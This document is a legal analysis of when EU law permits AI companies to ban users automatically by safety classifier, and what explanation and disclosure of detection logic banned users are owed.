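The large platforms' recent claims give percentages without the totals needed to interpret them. Meta claimed "13% fewer mistakes" without saying how many accounts it closes or restores. According to No AI Lockout, Google announced in November 2025 that it had cut incorrect suspensions of advertising accounts by more than 80% and resolved 99% of appeals within 24 hours. Those figures concern advertisers, and the appeals resolved quickly may have been rejected.

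Neither Anthropic's 10.6% reversal rate on appeal nor its reversals as a share of all bans (0.4%) measures the share of bans that were wrong. The holders of about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed in the first half of 2026, if each appealed once, and the people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone with years of stored work has a strong reason to appeal a mistaken ban, while a casual user may just open an account elsewhere. People who knowingly broke the rules may appeal too, and an operator of thousands of fake accounts may not bother.

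Appeal figures like Anthropic's don't show how many bans were wrong. Suppose the hypothetical service bans all 109,490 flagged users, 3.5% of them appeal, and it reverses the ban in 10.6% of those appeals. It would report about 3,830 appeals and 400 reversals, the same proportions as Anthropic's, although 91% of its bans were wrong. This could happen if reviewers rejected most of the justified appeals, or if few of the wrongly banned users appealed. A service that made only 400 mistakes and corrected them all on appeal could report the same numbers.

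A rising reversal rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's classifiers may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The company may also have banned many people on a ground that is easy to disprove, such as their location. Reversals also depend on the company's judgement of its own bans and give no information about people who misused the service without being caught. Anthropic could settle much of this by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all bans, including those not appealed, and publishing the share they found wrong for each ground.

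## When an automated ban is lawful, and the pending reform

An automated ban that significantly affects a user is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the user, authorised by law or based on the user's explicit consent (Article 22(2)). A company that acts without one of these grounds can be fined up to 4% of its turnover. Uber's fine for automatically blocking drivers equals about 1.9% of its 2025 turnover, based on the figures in Ravia and Hammer's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (2026).

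### Whether a contract makes the ban necessary

AI companies have contracts with most of their users, so the contract exception is the obvious one to try. It applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for entering into or performing the contract. The Court of Justice has interpreted the same word strictly in Article 6 of the GDPR, which allows a company to process the data it needs to perform a contract. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that such processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to the contract. The company has to show that it could not provide the main thing the customer signed up for without the processing, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. A clause in the terms of service is not enough, nor is showing that the processing is useful.

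A chatbot subscriber signs up mainly for access to the model, so it seems odd to call a ban, which ends that access, necessary for performing the contract. The company can answer that it sold access on conditions, and that enforcing them is part of performance. The EDPB's 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services partly support this answer. Under them, a company may rely on the contract for foreseeable steps in a normal customer relationship, such as payment reminders, but monitoring and profiling customers to prevent fraud probably goes beyond what the contract requires. A safety classifier that checks every conversation for misuse is closer to fraud monitoring than to a payment reminder.

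Even if the company needs to be able to ban users, it must still explain why software has to make the decision. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on Article 22 treat automation as unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But they accept that large numbers of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and uses software to draw up a shortlist.

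Anthropic could make a similar argument about its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would have taken 1.9 million hours, or the work of about 2,200 full-time reviewers. That is a serious obstacle, but the figure is worldwide, and the GDPR protects only some of those users. A company can also reserve human review for accounts with months of ordinary use, and not spend it on accounts that a script created an hour ago. The volume of bans is therefore a reason to automate some of them, but only a weak one when the user is a long-standing customer like the Lyon tester.

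A refusal of vetted access concerns the other half of the exception, which covers decisions necessary for *entering into* a contract. The Working Party's shortlist example fits a refusal better than it fits a ban. But Anthropic aims to answer individual applicants within two days, which is enough time for an employee to read the application. A company that promised an answer within a minute would have a better argument for automation, although a court might ask why the applicant needed an answer so quickly.

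The exception also requires a contract with the person affected. An employee who uses an AI service through the employer's account usually has no contract with the provider, and Marta has none with the Dublin vendor that scored her. But Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", which need not be the controller that makes the decision. The vendor could therefore try to rely on Marta's contract with the Spanish firm. It would still have to show that the contract made an automated misuse score necessary.

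### Whether urgency justifies a suspension

Speed is the best argument for leaving people out of the decision. Suppose an attacker uses a coding assistant to break into a hospital's network. Each request takes seconds, and the attacker may have copied the patient records before a moderator finishes reading the conversation.

Blocking only the dangerous answers harms an innocent user far less than a suspension, so a critic could argue that the company needs to do no more. But blocking works poorly against someone who keeps trying. If a classifier stops 95% of malicious prompts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting at least one prompt past it in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and a 92% chance in 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each block and similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason. Still, a company with evidence of repeated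 attempts can fairly say that blocking single replies is less effective than suspending the account.

The same argument does not justify an automatic permanent ban. Once the company has suspended the account, the attacker can't use it to send more requests, so the company loses very little by waiting for a moderator, who can read the conversation that afternoon. Neither a suspension nor a permanent ban prevents the attacker from opening a new account.

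Urgency also limits how long the suspension can last without review. An automatic suspension may be necessary to protect a hospital for three hours, but if nobody reviews the case for two weeks, the rest of the suspension is due to a staffing decision rather than urgency.

The Uber fine suggests that a contract does not excuse every temporary block. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of inflating fares with unnecessary detours or of accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The drivers had contracts with Uber, but the Dutch authority still found that Uber had breached the prohibition, so it must have thought that no exception covered the blocks. CNIL's notice of the fine doesn't mention the contract exception, so it gives little guidance on what Uber would have had to prove to rely on it. An AI company can argue that its case is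 different because a platform can often correct an inflated fare later, but an AI company can't take back working malware. That argument is much weaker when the company suspends people for spam or for creating a second account.

No court appears to have considered the urgency argument in a case about a safety classifier. A court that follows the *Meta* judgment closely might reject it at the outset, because preventing attacks on a hospital protects third parties and is not what the subscriber paid for. The contract exception is therefore a reasonable but uncertain basis for a short suspension in an apparent emergency, and a poor basis for an automatic permanent ban.

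### Whether a law authorises the ban

AI companies may find recital 71 of the GDPR more encouraging. It mentions automated decisions to monitor fraud and tax evasion, and to ensure "the security and reliability of a service provided by the controller". A classifier that stops people from using a model for cyberattacks arguably helps keep the service secure.

However, the recital mentions these purposes as examples of what EU or national law may expressly authorise. It does not itself authorise automated decisions, so the company still has to name a law that does.

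In SCHUFA (paragraphs 65 to 68), the Court of Justice said that law must lay down suitable measures to protect the person, including duties to use appropriate statistical procedures, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The person must also have at least the rights listed in Article 22(3), although that paragraph covers only the other two exceptions. This makes it harder to rely on a law that offers no review. The processing must also comply with the GDPR's general principles and have a legal basis under Article 6.

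Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act is an example of an authorising law that specifies the decision, the companies that may make it and the customer's protections. It lets insurers decide certain claims automatically. If an insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment and does not pay the claim in full, the customer can demand human intervention and contest the result, and the insurer must tell the customer about these rights.

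The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no comparable provision for chatbot bans. Its Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, including risk from how people use the models. These are models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The duty binds companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic if their models fall into this class, so it meets the requirement that the controller be subject to the law.

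The argument that Article 55 also authorises bans rests on the idea that a legislature that requires providers to mitigate the risk of misuse must also permit the means of doing so. A provider can't mitigate that risk if known attackers keep their accounts, and it can't monitor millions of conversations without software. The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance, lists monitoring inputs and outputs and restricting access to vetted users among its examples of safety measures.

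This argument has three problems. First, Article 55 does not mention decisions about individual users, and it lets the provider choose how to reduce the risk. Second, it gives users no right to human intervention or to contest a decision, so it fails the Court's test even on a generous reading. The code of practice can't fill that gap because it is not a law. Third, Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from specific exceptions, and Article 55 is not one of them.

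A company can comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR by using automatic blocks, short suspensions and bans that a person confirms. Many bans, such as those for spam or for using the service from an unsupported country, have nothing to do with systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act is more useful to a company as evidence that its reasons for monitoring are serious, which may help with its legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

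The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a more promising candidate where it applies. Its Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The EDPB has accepted that the DSA contains suitable safeguards for moderating illegal content. But Article 23 covers people who post on platforms, whereas the Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine, and a private request for exploit code is not a post. National legislatures could pass a specific law on dangerous uses of AI models, provided it included the necessary safeguards.

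### Why accepting the terms is not explicit consent

A company might instead write into its terms that users agree to automated enforcement. This is unlikely to count as explicit consent, even if every user ticks a box accepting the terms.

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 requires a written request for consent to be clearly separate from other matters, so a sentence within the terms of service is not enough. Consent is also unlikely to be freely given if the company refuses the service to everyone who withholds it, since automated bans are not part of the service the user is signing up for. Consent under Article 22 must also be explicit, which means the user must expressly agree to the automated decision itself, and clicking "create account" is too broad an agreement to meet that requirement.

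Even well-designed consent is a poor basis for safety enforcement, because people can withdraw it at any time. An attacker could withdraw consent before starting to write malware, and the company could then no longer rely on the consent exception to ban that user automatically. If it stopped automated bans for everyone who withdrew consent, the users it most needs to control could easily avoid them.

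Consent is more realistic where the user wants the decision and has a real alternative. For example, a company could let the Lyon tester choose between an automated decision on vetted access within a minute and an employee's decision within two days. If the tester chose the automated decision on a separate screen, after a short explanation of how the software decides, that could be explicit consent. An adult who needs to prove their age could similarly choose between an automated selfie check and a check by a person. The slower route has to work properly, though, because a user has little choice if it takes a month.

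### Flags that reveal someone's health

Some classifiers look for signs that a user is at risk of suicide or self-harm. Such a result is very likely health data, one of the GDPR's special categories. The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories to include information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. In the *Meta* judgment, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. If a classifier mistakes a novelist's draft chapter for signs of a personal crisis, the company has still recorded an inference about the novelist's health.

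Under Article 22(4), the contract exception is then not enough by itself, and the company needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. Article 9 lets a company process health data to protect someone's vital interests, such as their life, if the person is incapable of consenting, but Article 22(4) does not extend that ground to automated decisions. A company may therefore have a compelling reason to act on a self-harm flag and still not be allowed to let software make a significant decision alone.

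This rule allows most of what such a company wants to do. Displaying a helpline number or changing the tone of a reply does not significantly affect the user in the sense of Article 22, although Article 9 still applies to the health data. Closing the account of someone in distress does significantly affect them, particularly if they have been using it to ask for help, and so does sending the police to their home. A trained employee should make those decisions, and can also judge whether the danger is real. A company that operates around the clock therefore needs someone on call at night.

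If the company adds self-harm flags to a general trust score, a later ban for suspected malware could rest partly on health data without anyone intending it. The simplest solution is to keep those flags out of any score used to decide access to the service.

### Children and age prediction

Recital 71 says of automated decisions that "such measure should not concern a child." Read literally, this would stop Anthropic from automatically disabling accounts that appear to belong to minors. Oddly, the company would comply with the rule only when its system had mistaken an adult for a child.

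The Article 29 Working Party did not read the sentence as an absolute prohibition, because Article 22 does not mention children. It recommended that companies, as a rule, not rely on the exceptions to make significant automated decisions about children. It accepted that such decisions may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare, but said the company must then have safeguards suitable for children.

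Keeping a 13-year-old away from a service for adults is plausibly a welfare measure, but the company still needs one of the ordinary exceptions. The contract exception is hard to rely on because in many European countries a minor can't make a binding contract of this kind without a parent's agreement. The company may have to argue that the check is necessary to decide whether it can enter into or continue a contract. This argument has some force, since an adults-only service can't properly perform the contract without some way to tell who is an adult.

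It does not follow that the company may disable the account before checking. It could first ask for proof of age and restrict the account only if the user doesn't respond, or apply stricter filters while the check is pending. An immediate block is easier to defend if there are very strong signs that the user is a young child. An adult flagged for homework questions and teenage slang has a good argument that the company should have asked first.

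Children also have to be able to use the safeguards meant for them. A 15-year-old may not understand a notice about a "policy violation" or have the identity document that an appeal requires. A plain explanation, a way for a parent to help, and time to export schoolwork would meet the Working Party's recommendation better than the standard appeal form.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission wants to make the contract exception easier to use. On 19 November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU law on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The proposal would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that companies may make such decisions only under the existing conditions of contract, law or explicit consent. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision instead.

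*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticises the Commission for moving away from the general ban on automated decisions. This overstates the change in form, because a decision that meets none of the conditions would still be unlawful. But the paper is right that automated decisions would become easier to make. Under the current rule, the Lyon tester can argue that a moderator could have read the conversation before a permanent ban, but this argument would fail under the Commission's version.

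The company would still have to show that the ban itself was necessary for the contract, which is difficult if most of its detector's flags are false. In the earlier example, where 91% of flags were false, automatic bans would mostly end the contracts of customers who had not broken them. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would also apply, so the tester could demand human intervention after the ban.

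The EDPB and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. They opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That definition could affect safety classifiers more than the new Article 22 would. Suppose the Spanish firm replaces Marta's name with a random number before sending her messages to the Dublin vendor. The vendor could argue that it can't identify her, so her score is not personal data in its hands and Article 22 does not apply to its scoring. The Spanish firm, which knows who she is, would keep its own duties. The vendor's argument would fail if her messages contained her name or university, as chat messages often do.

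The member states, negotiating in the Council of the European Union, rejected much of this. The Council presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22 and the new definition of personal data. That version would have left the law on automated bans roughly as it is.

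The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), a draft of 22 June, keeps the Commission's idea about contracts in Recital 38. The recital again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it also clarifies that a company may decide automatically even if a human could have taken the decision. It adds that where several automated solutions are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one.

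That limit could matter a great deal to a banned user. A company would no longer have to compare its software with a human moderator, but would still have to compare one automated measure with another. An automatic suspension stops an attack as quickly as an automatic permanent ban and does less harm to an innocent user. If "less intrusive" refers to the effect on the person, the permanent ban might therefore still fail the test. The company would argue that the phrase refers only to how much personal data the software processes. On that reading, the limit would hardly help the user.

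A recital also carries less weight than an article. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes that what remained of several GDPR reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. But the word "necessary" is open enough for recital 38 to affect how courts read it. A company that relied on the recital alone would be in a stronger position than today, but a weaker one than under the Commission's wording.

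The same June draft would make some identity checks easier by permitting the use of biometric data to confirm someone's claimed identity, subject to safeguards such as keeping the data under the user's sole control (recital 34). But that permission would not satisfy the current Article 22(4) if software locked a user out because a selfie did not resemble a passport photo.

The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026 but reached a common position on 21 October, published as document ST 14756/26. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the changes made shortly before the vote included stronger protection for trade secrets and a Commission report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. White's summary of the GDPR amendments does not list automated decisions among them. The Council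 may have revised recital 38 after June, so a company should check the October wording before relying on the draft. The effect on an automated ban depends on whether the clarification about human decisions remains, and whether it appears in Article 22 or only in the recital.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament is expected to agree its own in February 2027. According to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb, members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. The Council and the Parliament can start negotiating only once the Parliament has a position, so this timetable rules out the deal by the end of 2026 that the EU's heads of government had asked for. Until a new law applies, companies have to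 justify automated bans under the current Article 22.

UK law already permits more automated decisions than either EU text. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, but keeps restrictions on decisions that use special category data. A company could therefore ban a UK user automatically without proving that the ban was necessary for a contract, while the same ban in the EU would need an exception.

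## What explanation a flagged user is owed

A company that closes accounts automatically has to explain how its system works to all users before it decides anything, and again to any banned user who asks. The second duty comes from Article 15(1)(h), which refers to the decisions described in Article 22(1) whether or not an exception permits them, so the company owes the user an explanation of the ban even if the ban was unlawful.

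### Notice in advance and explanation on request

Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require the company to tell people in advance that it makes Article 22 decisions about them, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data that users supply themselves, such as their prompts, and Article 14 covers data that the company gets elsewhere. The Dublin vendor receives Marta's messages from the Spanish firm, so it has to inform her under Article 14. The Court of Justice also applies Article 14 to personal data that a company generates itself, which would include a misuse score.

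An advance notice can only describe what may happen, such as that a classifier scans every message, that repeated flags can close an account, and that users may then lose stored work. The Article 29 Working Party recommends giving real, tangible examples of the possible effects. Because the notice is written before any particular account is closed, the Lyon tester has to request an explanation of the closure under Article 15(1)(h). The company normally has a month to answer.

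The two duties use almost the same words, which led to a long dispute about whether the second adds anything. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71 mentions one, and recitals do not bind companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Selbst and Powles's reply that the GDPR's rights together require an explanation in practice. In February 2025, the Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), by the law firm CMS, says this ended the debate.

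Explaining a ban well afterwards does not make up for failing to tell users in advance that software can make the decision. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Article 13(2)(f) required Meta to provide in advance the information that the Ghent court found missing, and the court also criticised the company's privacy policy. An AI company that writes in its policy only that it "may use automated systems to keep the service safe" could face the same criticism, because a reader would not learn that software can close an account by itself.

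### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone operator refused a customer, called CK, a €10-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score showed that she had very good credit, so either the operator had received a different result or the explanation left out whatever had counted against her.

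Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order and lost in October 2019, but it still gave CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought she had already received enough information. She went back to court, and the Administrative Court of Vienna appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

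The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the result. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

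The Court said the explanation's main purpose is to enable people to use their rights under Article 22(3), such as contesting the decision (paragraph 55). They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision (56). The Court therefore held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result (58 and 66). The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used (61). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used the data, although the release is not binding.

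Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since neither is concise and intelligible (59). This rules out much of the expert's list as an explanation. But a company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated (61). For profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data (62). The Court did not require this kind of explanation, which computer scientists call counterfactual.

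The Court also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she had a right to see it (64). The company also had to explain how it had reached the actual result and why this differed from the one she was shown (65). An AI company could easily make a similar mistake. If a banned user asks for an explanation in December and the company describes the account's current trust score, that score may have played no part in the November ban.

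The judgment gives users less help in checking whether an explanation is true. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court before it ruled, proposed that companies describe their method, their criteria and the weight of each. He also wanted the person to be able to verify an objective causal link between the method and the result. The Court adopted his phrase about a genuine right to an explanation but did not repeat his requirement of a verifiable link. It held only that people can check the accuracy of their personal data through the general right of access (63).

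Langenbucher and Bauer, two professors at Goethe University, think this leaves too much power with the company. *Explaining Credit Scores* points out that a company usually has many counterfactuals to choose from and can pick those that make its decision look best. Nobody without access to the model can easily tell if it has done so. The Court rejected disclosure of the formula on the ground that consumers wouldn't understand it. Langenbucher and Bauer regret this, because a consumer could have passed the formula to an expert who would. They propose that a neutral body, probably a regulator, examine the model and produce standard explanations. Until such a body exists, a banned user largely has to trust the company or take it to court.

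### A classifier without a simple reason

Dun & Bradstreet claimed to combine a few factors with equal weights. A neural classifier instead converts a message into numbers and passes them through a very large number of learned weights to produce a score. No single weight stands for "malware", and the engineers who trained the classifier may not know why one message scored 0.94 and a similar one 0.71.

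Suppose Elena, a recruiter in Milan who places security testers, pastes candidates' CVs into a chatbot and asks for summaries and interview questions. The CVs list exploits the candidates have written, and some include code samples. Between 3 and 12 November, a classifier flags twelve of her messages. The chatbot company's software closes any account with ten flags in 30 days, so it closes hers while she is recruiting for a client.

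Most of what happened to Elena is easy to explain. The company knows which messages and files the classifier read, whether it used stored memory, which rule it was enforcing, how many flags it counted and over what period, and that no employee looked at the account. These facts are all part of the procedure the company actually applied, and an ordinary log can record them exactly. Only the score of each message is hard to explain, so a company that cites the complexity of neural networks as a reason for explaining nothing is also withholding the steps it could easily describe.

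For the difficult step, the company can run parts of a message through the classifier again. One of Elena's messages contained a CV, a code sample and a request for interview questions. With a flagging threshold of 0.90, the results might look like this:

| Text given to the classifier | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| The whole message | 0.94 | Yes |
| Everything except the code sample | 0.91 | Yes |
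| Everything except the CV | 0.85 | No |
| The code sample alone | 0.80 | No |
| The CV alone | 0.60 | No |

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved. One common test, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls when the supposed reason is removed. By this test the CV is the better explanation, because removing it lowers the score by 0.09, while removing the code lowers it by only 0.03. Another test, sufficiency, measures how much of the score remains when everything except the supposed reason is removed. By this test the code is the better explanation, because it scores 0.80 by itself. Both tests are reasonable, but they support different explanations of Elena's flag.

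*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that this problem is general. It compares eight tests of faithfulness and proves that these two, along with a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It argues that tests can disagree in this way without any of them being a poor measurement. "The CV was the reason" can mean that the flag depended on the CV or that the CV was enough to cause it, and the word "faithful" doesn't settle which. The choice of test should therefore depend on what the explanation is for.

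Elena needs the explanation in order to contest the ban, and paragraph 62 of the judgment suggests telling her what would have led to a different result. The CV is the better answer for this purpose, because removing it would have prevented the flag and removing the code would not. The company should still test removing parts of the message together. If a message contains two CVs and either would be enough for a flag, removing one at a time changes nothing and wrongly suggests that neither mattered. Cutting text can also produce a message unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which makes the new score less reliable.

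American lenders have followed a similar rule for decades. When they refuse credit, they must state the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a method from Wells Fargo researchers that compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in score among groups of factors. An AI company could compare Elena with a user in good standing, but the result would depend on which user it chose. The CVs make her stand out from an average user, but she might differ from other technical recruiters only in the code samples.

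#### Reasons written after the ban

It would be quicker to give Elena's conversation to a language model and ask it to explain the ban, and the result would probably read well. However, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) notes, in its discussion of earlier research, that a convincing explanation is not necessarily accurate. A model given the malware policy and a conversation full of exploits may write that Elena "sought help to evade detection", because that is what people banned under the policy usually do. If the CVs triggered the classifier, that explanation is false, and Elena would waste her appeal denying an accusation that the model had made up.

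Some safety classifiers are language models, so a company might ask the classifier what would have changed its result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) tested this on seven models. The researchers asked each model to make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to change the details so that it would predict the opposite. They checked each answer by giving the changed details to the same model in a new conversation.

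When the models could make any change, their changes nearly always reversed the prediction but were often far too large to be informative. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the average share of answers that reversed it fell from 97% to 36%.

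For Elena, an answer of the first kind would be that the classifier would not have flagged a request for a lasagne recipe, which is true but doesn't help her. An answer of the second kind might be that she should have left out the word "exploit", which sounds helpful but may be wrong. The study used models from 2024 and 2025 and small tables of data, so it doesn't show how often a current safety classifier would make these mistakes. Either way, a company can check the answer by making the suggested change, running the message through the classifier again and telling Elena about it only if the flag disappears.

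#### What "actually applied" requires

The Court did not discuss neural networks or explanations generated after a decision. Its phrase "procedure and principles" suggests a fairly general description, so a company probably doesn't have to trace the computation through the network. But "actually applied" must at least exclude any reason the system did not use, even a plausible one. An approximate reason should be acceptable if the company has tested it and presents it as approximate, for example by writing that the CVs were "the main reason we could identify".

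The company also needs records from the time of the ban. If it has retrained the classifier since November, running Elena's messages through the new version won't show how the old one behaved. The company should keep the old version, or at least the scores and the results of a few removal tests, until the time for an appeal has passed. It should also choose its examples by a fixed rule, such as the most common type of flagged message. Otherwise it could show a court only the one message in which Elena joked about hacking her own office, which is the kind of selection Langenbucher and Bauer fear.

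### Three notices to the recruiter

The first notice the company might send is the kind many banned users receive:

> We have closed your account because your activity violated our Usage Policy.

This doesn't meet the Court's standard, because Elena can't tell which data the company used, or even whether the problem was her messages, her location or somebody else using her password. The company can send this text with the ban and still comply with Article 15(1)(h) by explaining more when she asks, but sending the same text in reply to her request would be risky.

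The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) has fined a financial company €492,000 in a comparable case. The authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that software had refused several customers credit cards despite their good credit. When they asked why, the company replied with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen.

The second notice names the rule, the period and the type of content:

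> Our software closed your account on 12 November under our rule against help with malware and hacking tools. Between 3 and 12 November, it flagged twelve of your messages. Most contained CVs or code samples that describe ways to break into computer systems.

Elena can now see what went wrong. She can reply that she is a recruiter, attach the client's job advertisement and point out that she never asked for working malware. A reviewer could check all of this in a few minutes. The notice is also short and can be understood without technical knowledge, as paragraph 58 requires.

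It still leaves out some of the data and doesn't explain how twelve flags became a ban. Two more sentences would probably be enough:

> The software scanned your messages and uploaded files. It closes accounts that are flagged repeatedly within 30 days. In our tests, nine of your twelve flagged messages would not have been flagged without the CVs, so your account would have stayed open.

With this addition, the notice very probably satisfies the judgment, if the company really ran the tests. It follows the suggestion in paragraph 62 and gives Elena a strong argument, because the ban depended on documents that other people wrote about their own careers. The company could also quote one of the flagged messages. The CVs contain the candidates' personal data, but Elena sent them, so she would learn nothing new about anyone.

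The third notice gives scores and thresholds:

> Classifier version 7.2 gave twelve of your messages scores between 0.91 and 0.97. The threshold for a flag is 0.90. Your account exceeded the limit of ten flags in 30 days.

As the only explanation, this notice probably fails for the same reason as a bare formula, even though it looks the most open of the three. Elena doesn't know what the classifier measures, which messages it flagged or what they had in common, so she can't dispute a score of 0.94 any better than CK could dispute "equal weighting". The company could add these figures to the second notice, which lacks them, because the Advocate General would let a company volunteer technical details if it also explains them in a way the person can understand.

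Elena may be entitled to some of the figures anyway. Her scores are her personal data, so she can request them under the general right of access, and a security expert could use them to look for errors. According to ICTRecht, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal made X disclose labels from its advertising system in Danny Mekić's case, because they only reflected a level of reliability and did not reveal the system's underlying logic. A threshold, by contrast, applies to every user and isn't information about her. An attacker could also use it to work out how far to go. If the company refuses to disclose protected information that the explanation would otherwise need, a regulator or court has to weigh that refusal.

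Ideally, the company would send the expanded second notice with the ban. If Elena has to request it and wait a month for the reply, she may appeal without knowing the reason for the ban, and her client may find another recruiter before it arrives.

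## How much of the detection logic may stay secret

Elena learns from the expanded notice that nine of her twelve flagged messages would have passed without the CVs, and she can use that information to get her account back. Someone who wanted malware could use similar information to learn which part of their messages got them flagged. This conflict is hard to avoid because the Court of Justice suggested explaining a decision by describing what would have changed it, which is also what an adversary wants to know.

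Even a careful notice can reveal more than the company intends. The company closed Elena's account after twelve flags and tells her that it would have stayed open with three, so the limit must be between four and twelve. That range would hardly help someone with one account, but someone who collected many such notices could narrow it.

### Three grounds for secrecy

A company may claim confidentiality for its detection logic to protect its investment, other people's privacy or the detector's ability to stop attacks. Each of these interests requires different evidence and a different solution.

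Under Article 2(1) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is protected as a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it and can't readily obtain it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A classifier's weights easily meet this definition, but a published usage policy does not.

An explanation can also reveal other people's personal data. In CK's case, the expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose a year of other consumers' scores. An AI company has the same problem if it flagged an account because another user reported it, but it can often solve this by leaving out that user's name.

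When details are kept secret to protect the detector's security, the people at risk from disclosure are the potential victims of an attack. Knowing that the threshold is 0.90 could help an attacker, but it is of little use to a competitor whose classifier uses another scale. A competitor could benefit greatly from learning an efficient way to label training data, even if that information is useless to an attacker.

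When drivers asked why Uber had deactivated their accounts, the company claimed, according to BDK Advokati, that its anti-fraud processes were trade secrets and that disclosure would help people circumvent them and give competitors an advantage. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence in April 2023. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court accepted neither the security argument nor the trade secrets argument. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber incurred €584,000 in penalty payments that October for failing to comply.

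The Amsterdam court reasoned that the exception in Article 15(4) of the GDPR protects others only when someone requests a copy of their data, not when they request an explanation. That reasoning now looks weak, because the Court of Justice has since allowed other people's rights to limit explanations too. The Amsterdam court also pointed out that Uber had not argued that refusing all information was necessary and proportionate. A company that withholds all information about a ban would face the same criticism today.

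A company that keeps its detection logic secret must still tell people that the detector exists. In its 2026 decision to fine Uber, the Dutch authority found that the company "has also violated the right to be informed", according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

### Showing the disputed material to an authority or court

The Vienna court in CK's case asked whether a company could show the disputed material only to an authority or court, an arrangement it called a black box. The authority or court would then check whether the material was a trade secret and whether the company's explanation was true.

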